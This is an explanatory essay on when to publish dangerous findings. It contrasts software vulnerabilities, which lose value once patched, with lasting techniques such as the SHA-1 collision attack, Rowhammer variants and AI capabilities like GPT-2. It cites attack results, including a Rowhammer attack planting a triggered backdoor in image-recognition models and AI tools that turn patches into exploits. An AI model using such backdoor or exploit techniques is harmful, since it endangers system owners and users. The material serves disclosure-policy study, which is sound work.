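# When to publish a dangerous finding: software bugs that lose value and AI methods that do not

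## How software disclosure rules came to be applied to AI research

People who study software and people who build AI systems sometimes find things that would help an attacker, and must then decide whom to tell, in what order and how soon. A disclosure rule sets out the answers in advance. Software security has had such rules for decades, although specialists still argue over the details. AI researchers began looking for their own around 2018 and took much of the vocabulary from software.

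A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in a particular piece of software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. For example, a clinic's booking website might put a number at the end of each web address and show a stranger's appointment to a patient who changes the number. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, such as a small program that runs through all the numbers and saves every appointment. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, such as a check that the appointment belongs to the person who has logged in. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day, or 0-day, while the public does not know of it, because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

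Capability knowledge is know-how, such as a training method or an attack technique, that is not tied to one flawed product. An example is knowing how to make a computer imitate a particular person's voice. Someone who can do this can ring an employee, sound like the boss and ask for a payment. No software update can end the trick, because it relies on the ordinary way people recognise each other's voices.

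### Why security researchers publish

Security specialists spent a long time arguing against keeping flaws secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains the design. They grant that secrecy can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and an attacker may find it too. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers shared flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Some favoured full disclosure, which means giving everyone all the details at once. This can give criminals a way to attack before any patch exists.

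Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, which means first telling whoever can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed or fixed delay. During the delay the finding is under embargo, meaning that selected defenders know of it but nobody has published it. The older name is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps finders and vendors agree on timing, and its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the two terms as synonyms.

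In the clinic's case, the finder writes to the company privately, the company changes the code on its server, and the flaw is gone for every patient at once. A flaw in a program on people's own computers takes longer to fix because each person has to install the update. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap. The finder then publishes the details, which are useless against any machine that has the patch, so an attacker who reads them a year later has fewer places to try them. One of the goals CERT/CC lists for the process is to "reduce the population of vulnerable product instances as quickly as possible".

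Publishing also tells users that they need to update and shows other programmers which mistake to avoid. A vendor who knows the publication date has a reason to hurry. According to CERT/CC, finders typically still hold back the working exploit, to slow down attacks on unpatched machines. Governments now back this arrangement. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a joint guide from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the US National Security Agency, and Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity centres, among others.

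All of this assumes that somebody can write a patch and that people will install it.

### The "AI 0-day" proposal of 2018

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security and policy met in Oxford for a two-day workshop on malicious uses of AI. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended that AI researchers adopt good practice from fields with more experience of such problems, such as computer security. In an appendix, under the heading "Responsible 'AI 0-Day' Disclosure", they asked whether the AI community should have a norm for reporting flaws in AI systems privately to the affected developers and companies before publication. They had in mind flaws such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misread them, and training data that an attacker has poisoned. They also raised harder questions,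 including who should receive the report and what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system.

So far the comparison with software is close. An image recogniser that misreads an altered road sign is a product, and whoever finds the flaw can contact its developer.

In the same document, Brundage and colleagues also discussed whether researchers should delay publishing new capabilities, again citing computer security as a precedent. Their example was software that synthesises the voice of a chosen speaker, which they thought well suited to criminal use. They imagined institutions that would withhold a result until safety measures existed, while the researchers kept the credit for it. They also stressed the benefits of openness and warned companies against using misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. The comparison with software bugs is much looser here, because safety measures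 have to take the place of a patch and there is often no vendor responsible for producing them.

### GPT-2 and the replies to it

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI applied the idea to an AI capability when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 had been trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could continue for paragraphs in prose that often looked human. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. The company withheld the trained model, the dataset and the training code, released a much smaller version with a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

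OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger versions to selected partners. It called this approach staged release, which meant releasing a series of increasingly large models, with time in between to see what people did with them.

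OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step in the release looked small. But another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too little to rely on alone.

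OpenAI's nine-month delay differed from a software embargo, during which a vendor writes a patch. OpenAI spent the time watching for misuse and studying detection. At the end it had no fix to release, only a detector that, as it admitted, would also help people evade detection. The delay did produce knowledge about the risk, which has some value, but it did not remove the flaw.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended OpenAI and argued that the only sustainable path for AI research was to weigh how released models could be misused. The makers of rival models used the language of computer security to argue for release.

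Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) they reported that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of about 92 per cent for the largest version. They argued that if researchers kept such generators private, there would be little recourse against people who built their own. Building one was cheap, at $25,000 for computing and $10,000 for collecting the data. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers defended the release using threat modelling, the security practice of studying the attacks an adversary might use. His team published the smaller models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. He was unhappy with this arrangement because his team had made up the vetting rules itself.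 He wanted community norms that would discourage releasing attacks without defences.

The point about detection is the best one in the exchange because it gives publication a defensive use. But in Grover's own results, accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was larger than the detector, so the defence worked best for defenders who could match the generator's size.

Salesforce, a business software company, released its model CTRL in full in September 2019. At 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest language model then open to the public. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the decision with information security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Nitish Keskar and colleagues described the release's precautions in *CTRL* (2019). Experts at the Partnership on AI, a body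 that works on AI norms, reviewed the plan beforehand, and the team worked through scenarios of malicious use. Users also received a code of conduct, which the team conceded had no legal force.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University described how two master's students with no experience of language modelling rebuilt the full-sized GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. They reasoned that if the students could do it, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that releasing the copy was a reasonable step towards countering abuse. However, the students started from Grover's published code and found they could reuse much of it, including its settings. Their success is good evidence that copying is cheap once somebody has published something similar, but weaker evidence about how long GPT-2 would have stayed out of reach otherwise.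 According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model before its own full release, and some of those groups also chose to release in stages.

GPT-2 itself stopped being worth guarding long ago. By May 2024, anyone could train its smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

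### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

Both camps had borrowed from software practice, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether that was justified. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that language models were not dangerous, but later referred to computer security and argued that their dangers were a reason for openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a bug, and criticised OpenAI's much longer delay by comparison. A month may be enough when a vendor is writing a patch, and Shevlane and Dafoe set out which facts about language models would determine whether it suits them too.

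How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication gives them little if they could discover the finding themselves or get it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the argument that another laboratory would soon publish the same thing. An idea that takes a skilled team and a lot of computing to put into practice is also less useful to a petty criminal than a finished tool. Publication most helps people who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and who falls within it depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps strong teams that had not thought of it, code helps weaker teams, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford the training.

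The same two questions apply to defenders, who may also already know about the finding or lack the means to act on it. For disclosure to help them, somebody also has to work on a solution, a solution has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it without burdening them too much.

Software does well by these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also find bugs fairly easily on their own, so silence protects less. Master-key locks do less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the key that opens every door in a building from a key that opens one. He saw no simple and complete fix short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to make that change by hand in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security,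 where publishing was normal. Nuclear engineering is even less like software, since the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon by building a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider many misuses of AI more like flaws in physical locks than software bugs. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the habit of trusting a familiar voice. People cannot easily drop that habit and mostly would not want to. Detection is only a partial defence. Grover's developers found that fake articles that had already slipped past a detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for faked voices might have to listen in on everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real ones. The defenders are often companies such as Facebook,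 whose own AI researchers might well reach the same insight without a published paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication probably helps security less in AI than in software, and that in a significant fraction of cases it does more harm than good. They compared kinds of cases and did not count attacks or measure how long defences took, and they expect the answer to vary within AI. Their framework covers only security, leaving out the benefits of openness for economic growth, science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. They acknowledge that a paper that harms security may therefore still be worth publishing, and offer their analysis as one input to the decision.

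The argument depends on how hard a fix is to make and distribute, which is separate from how long the information stays useful. A bug in a hospital monitor that nobody can update is about as hard to fix as anything in AI, but it disappears when the last monitor is scrapped, while a technique for imitating voices will still work on next year's computers. Shevlane and Dafoe come closest to addressing this difference in an appendix, where they advise researchers to judge a whole line of work rather than a single paper. One objection to the alarm over GPT-2 had been that nobody could steer its text well enough for propaganda, but within months Grover and CTRL had begun to remove that limitation.

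A disclosed bug should become less useful to attackers as machines are patched or retired. A published method doesn't depend on a shrinking supply of flawed machines, and other people keep improving it. If this difference holds, a delay that is right for a bug may achieve very little for a method. It may not always hold, because some machines are never patched, and defenders can adapt until an old technique is no longer useful. This leaves open how long each kind of finding stays useful to attackers and how much that should affect when it is published.

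## Telling a single flaw from a reusable technique

Someone who holds a dangerous finding should first work out what kind of finding it is. An embargo makes sense if somebody can use the time to remove the weakness, and that depends more on the weakness than on whether the finder works in software or in AI. Four questions help to tell a single flaw from a technique that people can use again elsewhere:

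- Does it work on one product or on many?
- Can one party remove the weakness?
- Does the fix end the attack, or only this version of it?
- Can other people build on it?

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask versions of two of these questions: whether a fairly superficial change could remove a weakness, and whether somebody can impose the change centrally, as the owner of a website can. They wanted to know whether publication helps attackers or defenders, but the answers also help estimate how long a finding will last. The table applies all four questions to five findings.

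| Finding | One product or many? | Can one party remove the weakness? | Does the fix end the attack? | Can others build on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding error in the clinic's website | One | Yes, the company that runs it | Yes | Hardly |
| A flaw common to most memory chips | Many, from several makers | No | Often only one version | Yes |
| A mathematical attack on a cryptographic standard | Every product that uses the standard | A standards body can withdraw it, but every user has to switch | Yes, for those who switch | Yes |
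| Altered inputs that mislead a type of AI model | Many models, with varying success | No, each developer has to act | Often only one version | Yes |
| A training method | No particular product | No | The method itself has nothing to fix | Yes |

The clinic's bug is the simplest case, because the attack stops working once the company changes its code. But the bug is also an instance of a general mistake, showing a record to anyone who types its number. Whoever first noticed that websites make this mistake had a reusable technique. Each website was easy to fix, but no single company could fix them all, and programmers can make the same mistake again.

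A training method fits the questions least well because it has no weakness of its own. If a method lets people imitate voices, for example, a bank could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but that would end only one use of the method.

The answers sometimes conflict. For example, a standards body can in theory act for everyone, but its users may take decades to follow. When they do conflict, the most useful question for choosing a publication date is whether a fix would end the attack, because a disclosure deadline is mainly meant to produce a fix.

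### SHA-1 and the slow replacement of a standard

Computer security had lasting attack techniques long before anyone worried about publishing AI research. One of the best documented is an attack on SHA-1, a hash function that became a US government standard in 1995. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its digital fingerprint. According to NIST, the US standards body, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and even a slight change to the file changes the fingerprint dramatically. Programs therefore compare fingerprints to check that a website or document is genuine.

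A digital signature normally covers the fingerprint of a document instead of the whole text. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision. A forger who can make a collision could prepare two insurance contracts with very different terms, ask a customer to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other.

SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so there are 2^160 possible ones. A forger trying random files to find two with the same fingerprint needs far fewer attempts than that, because each new file can match any earlier one. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^160, so a match becomes likely at around n = 2^80. That is about a million billion billion attempts, which is too many to be practical.

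In February 2005, three Chinese cryptographers announced a method for finding a collision in SHA-1 in 2^69 attempts, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force. Nobody had yet used it to produce one. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, Schneier (2005) extrapolated from an earlier code-breaking machine and estimated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could do the work in 56 hours. He told ordinary users not to panic but urged the industry to move to other hash functions. He quoted an old saying from inside the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and expected this attack to improve too.

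The first real collision came 12 years later, in February 2017, when Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, produced two PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported that the first phase of the work took 6,500 years of processor time and the second took 110 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. According to SecurityWeek, renting computers from Amazon for the second, more expensive phase would have cost about $560,000, or $110,000 for anyone willing to wait for cheap spare capacity.

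Leurent and Peyrin calculated in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that the price of a collision had fallen to $11,000 by 2020. They also produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, in which the forger chooses how each of the two files begins. This is more dangerous because the files can begin with, say, two different people's names. The computation ran for two months on 900 rented graphics cards. They estimated its cost at $45,000 but had paid $75,000, partly because rental prices were higher at the time.

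These prices don't measure quite the same thing. The 2005 figure would have bought a machine that its owner could use repeatedly, the 2017 figure leaves out the first phase, and the 2020 figures are rental bills for one collision each. The amount of computation is a cleaner measure. Leurent and Peyrin put it at 2^69 for the original attack and 2^61.2 for theirs, about 220 times less. Better methods account for that reduction, and cheaper computing lowered the price further.

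While the attack improved, SHA-1 was being phased out. In March 2006, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to use its successor, SHA-2, for them after 2010. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and banned that use at the end of 2013. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, as SecurityWeek reported. The first collision came less than two months later.

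The replacement was far from complete. Leurent and Peyrin noted that a trusted authority still sold SHA-1 certificates and that many email programs would accept them. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the remaining uses by 31 December 2030, after which the federal government will not buy encryption modules that still rely on SHA-1. NIST will keep the specification available after that date because people may need it to handle information from before the deadline.

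If NIST keeps to its date, SHA-1 will be retired nearly 26 years after the theoretical attack. The attack never stopped working, but it became less useful to forgers because fewer programs trusted SHA-1 fingerprints. Replacing a standard is a form of adaptation, meaning a defensive change other than a patch.

Publishing the SHA-1 attack in 2005 probably did more good than harm, although the technique was permanent. SHA-2 already existed and could replace SHA-1. The attack also required so much computation at first that defenders had 12 years' warning before anyone publicly demonstrated a collision. Publication would have been much worse if the attack had required little computation and the standard had had no successor.

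### Rowhammer and its variants

SHA-1 was a standard that one body could withdraw, but Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, exploits the physical behaviour of ordinary computer memory. Memory chips store bits in closely packed rows of cells. *Thunderhammer* (2025) explains that a program that repeatedly reads the same rows can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This lets the program change data it has no permission to touch, and a well-placed change can give an attacker control of the computer.

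Manufacturers have responded with several defences. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits to detect and repair a limited number of flips. Target row refresh (TRR) recharges the rows next to one that a program is hammering. The TRRespass attack got round TRR, and a later attack, Blacksmith, did so by reading some rows much more often than others. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists many more variants, including Phoenix, which works on DDR5, the newest generation of ordinary memory. Attackers can also start from a web page, a network card or a device in a Thunderbolt port. Hardware defences have multiplied too, and *SoK* (2025) reviews a decade of them.

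Attackers have not made steady progress. Specialists expected Rowhammer to get worse as manufacturers packed memory cells more tightly, but *ρHammer* (2025) reports that the attacks had not become as potent as expected. Defences kept the attack from working well on the latest Intel processors until *ρHammer* introduced a new way of accessing memory, using instructions that fetch data in advance.

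The same thing happened on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many AI models. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's GPUs, and in July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC, which stopped the attack. In August 2026 the same three researchers and a colleague at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that works with ECC switched on.

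The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that GPUHammer had flipped about 16 bits per gigabyte of memory, while GPUThor flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 on the four cards tested, with ECC switched off. Much of the improvement came from the uneven reading pattern that Blacksmith had introduced for ordinary memory in 2021. ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but with three it can miscorrect the data and report no error. With ECC on, a day of hammering produced 11 errors on one card that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. Each of the 11 stopped every program on the card. The team reused exploit code from earlier work for the last step, taking over the host computer.

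NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August, the paper appeared on 25 August, and the team planned to release its exploit code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Those 12 weeks gave owners time to follow the team's advice to stop sharing cards between customers, watch the error counters and restrict untrusted programs. Such a delay is worth having, but it could not lead to a full repair, because no update can change the memory cells on a card someone has already bought.

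Other researchers have used Rowhammer against AI models. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) used it to plant a backdoor in small image-recognition models while they were running. Images containing a hidden trigger then misled the models nearly 90 per cent of the time, although the models still classified more than 83 per cent of normal images correctly. It builds on earlier attacks of the same kind, which were unreliable because every memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells.

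It is harder to say how much damage Rowhammer has done. In October 2026 the chip company AMD slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against it. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), pointed out that there had been no real incidents so far, but the defence was already affecting ordinary users. A technique can therefore stay usable for 12 years without becoming popular with criminals, perhaps because they have easier methods. Someone deciding whether to publish has to estimate the likely harm separately from how long the technique will stay usable.

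### Patching, mitigating and retiring

Defenders can patch a weakness, mitigate it or retire the system that has it. Patching removes the weakness and keeps the system in use, as when the clinic's company corrects its website. Mitigating leaves the weakness in place but makes an attack harder, more expensive or easier to notice. Examples are ECC for Rowhammer and, for the SHA-1 attack, the free tool Google offered in 2017 to detect files made with it. Retiring means taking the system out of use, usually in favour of another.

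For a single flaw, the vendor can say when a patch will be ready, and the finder can end the embargo then. A mitigation for a reusable technique can also have a release date, but the attack may still work afterwards in another form. Retiring the affected system ends the attack, but that may take longer than any finder could reasonably stay silent.

A fix can also take away a feature users want to keep. The master-key attack that Matt Blaze published in 2003 didn't depend on one company's product and needed no software. The only complete remedy is to stop using master keys, but owners had bought the locks for the convenience of one key for every door, so many had good reason to leave them in place despite the risk. Programs that moved from SHA-1 to SHA-2, by contrast, still had a hash function.

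AI models allow all three responses in principle, but patching is the least dependable. A programmer can often find the faulty line in an ordinary program. An AI model's behaviour comes from a complicated interaction between its training data and the training algorithm, so there may be no single faulty part to correct. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a summary of a workshop for specialists in both fields, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned that removing a weakness may require expensive retraining or may be impossible. Retraining can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They thought developers would therefore rely more on mitigation and might leave models with known weaknesses online.

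Musser and colleagues also distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which includes the software, sensors and rules around the model. If a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's conversations, the company can patch the website like any other. The label "AI vulnerability" is therefore little help in predicting which remedy will work.

Some weaknesses in models are short-lived too. Companies may update a model often with new data, or adapt it separately for many devices, and an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. An altered photograph that misled last month's image recogniser may not mislead today's, but an attacker who has a general method for making such photographs can apply it again to the new version. Someone who has tried an attack on only one version of one model does not yet know whether they have found a single flaw or a reusable technique. Testing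 it on a few other versions or models takes little effort and would tell them more.

Defenders may also disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses, which makes facial recognition harder. The person could be trying to evade the system or just shading their eyes from the sun, and a developer who regards this as normal use has no reason to work on a patch.

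A company can easily retire a model that it runs only on its own servers, but it can't retire copies that other people have downloaded. Replacing a model also helps only if the new one lacks the weakness. Cryptographers moved from SHA-1 to functions they believed were secure, whereas a new AI model may share the old one's weakness if its developer trained it in a similar way.

### Papers that contain both

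The useful distinction is between flaws and techniques, and both occur in software and in AI. A single paper can contain both. Leurent and Peyrin's 2020 paper on SHA-1 presented a better method for making collisions, which is a technique. It also described a flaw that let an attacker impersonate users of GnuPG, a program for signing and encrypting messages.

Users of GnuPG vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. Leurent and Peyrin made two keys whose identity certificates had the same SHA-1 fingerprint. One carried the victim's name, and the other carried the attacker's name and picture. An attacker could ask someone to sign the key in the attacker's name and then move the signature to the key in the victim's name. Anyone who trusted that signature would accept the attacker's messages as the victim's.

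Leurent and Peyrin notified GnuPG's developers, and the modern version of the program now rejects such signatures. The problem is listed as CVE-2019-14855 in the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. But the older version of GnuPG still used SHA-1 by default when the paper came out, and the method for making collisions remained usable against any other program that trusted SHA-1.

Someone with a paper like this should classify its parts separately. The GnuPG flaw suited an ordinary embargo because a known group of developers could fix their program quickly. No one could have countered the collision method in that time, so publishing it needed a different justification, such as convincing the remaining users of SHA-1 to switch.

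The same division can apply to an AI paper that demonstrates a new attack on a named chatbot. The company may be able to block the inputs in the paper within days. If the paper also explains how to generate new inputs, whether to publish that explanation is a separate decision. Leaving out the code may slow people down, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing an idea without practical tools often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply.

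### Signs of a wrong classification

A finder can get the classification wrong, and the mistake usually becomes visible later. One sign is that a deadline arrives without a fix because none was possible in that time. In 2017 Google applied its usual policy for software bugs to the SHA-1 collision, and Stevens and colleagues said they would wait 90 days before releasing code that made pairs of PDFs with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Google had already added protection to Gmail, and other companies could use the time to do something similar. But SHA-1 itself could not be repaired in 90 days, because any change would have produced different fingerprints, and every program would have had to adopt the new function. OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2 also ended without a fix.

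A vendor may miss a deadline because it was slow, so a missed deadline alone doesn't prove that the finding is a reusable technique. The finder should ask what the vendor would deliver with another three months. If the answer is a tested patch, the finding still looks like a single flaw, and a short extension may be reasonable. If nobody can describe the finished fix, extending the deadline will not help.

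Variants that keep appearing after a fix are another warning sign that a finding is a reusable technique. NVIDIA's advice to switch on ECC was correct for GPUHammer, but the history of Rowhammer on ordinary memory gave good reason to expect another version. When a variant appears, the next finder should treat the whole line of attacks as a technique and stop assuming that the latest fix will be the last.

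Finders can also make the opposite mistake of treating an ordinary flaw as a permanent danger and telling nobody. The vendor then never learns of it, and every user remains open to attack. So it is worth looking for a fixable flaw even in a finding that seems hopeless. Leurent and Peyrin were able to get one widely used program to stop relying on SHA-1, even though they could not make SHA-1 itself safe.

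## How quickly a disclosed bug loses its value to attackers

Someone who has found a single flaw needs to estimate how long it will stay dangerous after disclosure. Attackers lose targets as users install the patch. A finding's half-life is the time it takes to lose half its value to attackers. For an ordinary bug, the simplest estimate of the half-life is the time users take to patch half of the affected machines.

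After a patch is released, attackers try to build a working exploit while users try to install the update before anyone attacks them. If attackers need two months and most users update within a week, few machines will still be vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If attackers need only a day, they can start while nearly every machine is still vulnerable.

### How attackers learn from a patch

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what the patch changed. Suppose each clinic ran the booking program on its own server. An attacker who saw that the update added a check on who owns an appointment would know that older copies lacked it, and what to try at a clinic that had not updated. The vendor can keep its announcement vague, but it has to send the change to everyone, including attackers.

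This comparison used to take skill and patience. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it so quick that assuming no delay between patch and exploit is now "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Silvanovich works at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and the team is shortening its disclosure deadlines partly for this reason. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has also found an AI framework built to analyse security patches and generate exploits.

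In two cases from 2026, attackers began exploiting disclosed flaws within days. Google saw one group exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* mentions a pair of WordPress flaws that attackers were using widely after about three days.

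A finder should therefore treat the danger as starting on the day the vendor ships the fix. Delaying the technical write-up by another month helps only against attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the patch.

### Why time-to-exploit figures disagree

The best-known data series on how quickly attackers exploit bugs comes from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Mandiant's head of consulting explains in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

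The negative numbers come from zero-days, which attackers were already using before the vendor released a fix. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus 7 days, which describes neither flaw. Such samples contain many zero-days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study of 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, 97 of which attackers exploited as zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024.

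A finder whose bug nobody else knows about can ignore the negative average and consider how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after learning of it from its disclosure. The BeyondTrust and WordPress cases suggest a few days for an attractive target.

Other measurements for 2025 are quite different. The credit-rating agency Moody's put the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at 44 days, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws enter the catalogue months or years after publication.

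Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to trace every such date to a public record. They found a dated patch for only 15.7 per cent of the 3,758 flaws that had some evidence of exploitation. After they set aside the least reliable dates, evidence of a patch came first for 307 flaws and evidence of exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. They could not tell the order for another 89.

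They also found that most "exploitation dates" were the dates on which a catalogue had listed the flaw. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day, but attackers clearly had not started exploiting all of them that day. One data collector had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, and these records made up 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in a first version of the measurement.

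So the exact number of days is not very reliable. The evidence that the time was getting shorter is stronger, because Mandiant, Moody's and Rapid7 all found this using different methods.

Most bugs never attract an attacker. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation of 0.8 per cent of serious flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1 per cent in 2022. A bug's half-life matters mainly for the minority that attackers want to exploit.

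### How long users take to patch

Moody's reported in October 2026 that the median time to patch a flaw was 87 days if attackers were known to have exploited it and 107 days otherwise. The data came from the security-ratings firm Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Moody's cautioned that patching times might have changed since then.

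Other studies give much shorter times, mostly because they measure something else. CyberScoop reported patching figures for more than 13,000 organisations from the annual data breach study by the telecoms company Verizon. Red Sky Alliance's *Poor Cyber Hygiene Can Hurt Your Credit Rating* quotes an earlier Moody's result on flaws used in ransomware attacks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the records that Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied to Verizon.

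| Source | What it measured | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi | From detecting a known exploited flaw to closing it | 9 days |
| CyberScoop, on Verizon | Until an organisation had fully patched a flaw | 43 days |
| Red Sky Alliance, on Moody's | Ransomware-linked flaws at companies that Moody's rates | About 59 days |
| Poireault, on Moody's | Known exploited flaws | 87 days |
| Poireault, on Moody's | Flaws with no known exploitation | 107 days |

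A company with a thousand machines might patch half of them in nine days and still take months to reach the last one. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Its 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching, and so leaves out the slowest cases.

Survival analysis avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it to track how many patients in a group are still alive after each week or year. Security researchers use it to track how many machines are still unpatched, and they include machines that remain unpatched when the study ends. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) mentions one such study, which followed software updates on 8.4 million computers over five years.

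Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) applies the method to more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. It reports that 85 per cent of affected machines were still open to critical flaws when CISA listed those flaws as exploited. The figure fell to 63 per cent after a week, 33 per cent after 21 days and 12 per cent after 90 days.

Those figures imply a half-life of about 16 days over the first three weeks and about 47 days from then until day 90. The remaining machines are harder to reach, and Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment whose owners keep putting off the fix. Across all listed flaws, Abbasi found that 35 per cent of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27 per cent in 2024, and that about 9 per cent showed no sign of closing soon.

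Qualys concludes that companies should automate their patching, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Organisations that use its software probably also patch faster than those that don't track flaws in their systems, so 87 days may be closer to the true figure for organisations in general.

Long delays in fixing the last vulnerable computers aren't new. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes two severe flaws in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic. Thirty per cent of the computers open to the first flaw four days after disclosure were still open to it about 180 days later. The second flaw affected 11 per cent of the secure servers among the million most popular websites after two days, and 3 per cent after 60.

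### Adding up the exposure

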